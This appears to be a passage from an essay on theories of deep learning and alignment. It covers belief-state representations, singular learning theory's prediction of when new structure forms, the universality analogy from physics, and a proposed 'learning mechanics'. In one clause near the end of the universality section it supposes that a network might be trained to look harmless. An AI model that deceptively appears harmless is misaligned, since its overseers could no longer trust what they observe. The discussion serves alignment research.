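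The networks in the original experiments had no goals, and their predictions did not change the process they were predicting. Their task was also easier than predicting real language. Shai and colleagues note that for real language the ideal belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so a real model must compress it. This is Demski and Garrabrant's problem of an agent whose model has to fit inside the world it describes. Keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the process is one way to compress, but nobody knows what else large models do or what they lose by compressing.

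### When does structure form?

The belief-state theory describes what a trained network will contain but gives little indication of when during training it will appear. Singular learning theory, which builds on Sumio Watanabe's work, might help predict the timing. If Yudkowsky is right that some dangerous behaviour will emerge only in more capable systems, a theory of when new structure forms would be very valuable.

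The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates all of them on the data. For each region of similar solutions, it gives an approximate score, and the region with the lowest score is the most probable:

score ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the solution is. In the simplest models λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are different because many settings of the weights do exactly the same thing, which lowers λ. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.12 and a λ of 2, while a better one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20:

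| Training examples | Crude solution | Better solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 134 | 238 |
| 100,000 | 12,023 | 10,230 |

The learner prefers the crude solution until it has seen about 8,100 examples and then switches quite suddenly. A researcher who could measure λ for both solutions could predict roughly when the switch would happen. The networks with noisy symbols also went from a simple solution to a more accurate one, but Shai and colleagues attribute this to a preference built into the architecture and did not use singular learning theory to predict it.

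Wentworth expects to need singular learning theory, but a commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* objects that the theory models the wrong kind of learning. It describes Bayesian learning, which takes every setting of the weights into account at once. Gradient descent uses only local information and moves between solutions in small steps, so it may never reach a solution that Bayesian learning would favor.

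The commenter gives the example of a solution with 1,000 parts. If it is useless until all of them are in place, the search time grows like e^(1000c), for some constant c. If training can assemble it in pieces of at most 50 parts, each of which helps a little, the time grows like e^(50c). With c = 0.1, those factors are about 10⁴³ and 148. So whether a network learns a solution may depend more on whether useful partial versions lead up to it than on how good the finished solution is. The commenter has not worked out the mathematics and still thinks the Bayesian version is a good place to start. But predicting when a dangerous capability will appear would require the version that covers gradient descent.

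### How physicists found universality

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's agenda, who shares the centre's taste for rigorous mathematics, argues that physicists got their best theories by starting from observation rather than theory. They first noticed that quite different systems sometimes behave alike, which they call universality. For example, certain magnets close to the temperature where they lose their magnetism follow the same laws as a fluid close to its critical point.

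Lev Landau and others then worked out that a large class of systems looks the same once you ignore the fine detail. This led to renormalization, a method for tracking how a description changes with scale, and eventually to much of modern quantum field theory. The commenter, who calls mathematics "a dance, not a hammer", thinks that if Landau's generation had tried to analyse every conceivable magnet-like system from the start, they would have made grand claims with little to show for them.

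Alignment theorists have a reason to avoid starting from observed systems, because an assumption that holds for today's networks might fail for a more capable one. The commenter replies that this depends on the assumption. An assumption that some quantity is exactly zero fails at the slightest change. The assumptions behind renormalization survive small changes, and people can tell when a large change breaks them. If alignment theory could rest on assumptions like these, it would not need to cover every possible mind.

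The centre's side replied that the two did not differ much. Its researchers study small networks, such as those that pick the largest of several numbers, to learn by applying their ideas rather than to test claims about real models.

The belief-state work fits the commenter's history fairly well. The theory came before any measurement of a network, but it grew out of the study of chaotic physical systems, and the researchers tested it on the smallest networks they could. The experiments then showed that trained networks represent beliefs linearly, which the theory had not required. The noisy-symbol experiment is also a small example of an assumption surviving a change, because the networks stayed near ten dimensions when the five processes were no longer quite independent. However, the physicists had a great advantage, because the magnets they studied were not being trained to look harmless,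 as a network might be.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory is already starting to form. Like Yudkowsky, they describe training large models as closer to alchemy than science. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would start from the basic equations of training and make quantitative predictions that anyone can check. It would mostly describe averages and other coarse statistics, much as a theory of gases describes temperature and pressure without following each molecule.

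Their most practical example is about the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training. The best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and finding it by trial and error on a large one is expensive. Theorists studied what happens as networks become infinitely wide and derived how the rate should change with width:

rate = base rate × (width)^c

If c is −1 and a rate of 0.008 works best for a small network, a network 32 times as wide should use 0.00025. Developers can now tune a small network and transfer the settings to a large one. The theory predicts an untested case at a scale where mistakes are expensive, so it passes the generality test as few interpretability findings do. But it strictly applies only to infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

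Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact laws. They think theory can help by showing when the field's assumptions hold, such as that features are directions or that only a few are active at once, and by explaining why training produces the mechanisms researchers find. They hope the study of training will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. In return, interpretability gives theorists something definite to explain. Simon and colleagues mention the modular addition networks and the belief-state fractal as examples.

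They also review the evidence that different networks converge on similar representations, as Wentworth hopes. Networks with different architectures, and even networks trained on images and on text, seem to develop more similar representations as they get larger and better. But they cite a 2026 result that the amount of convergence found depends heavily on how similarity is measured, so the problem of units also arises when comparing networks.

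A theory-first researcher would find much to like in this programme, especially its insistence on first principles and on stating where the theory fails. Its stated aims include rigorous foundations for AI safety. But its proponents accept that a theory of averages is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They put a model's goals at a third level, which they call psychology. They consider this level the furthest from learning mechanics, and it is the one MIRI worries about most.
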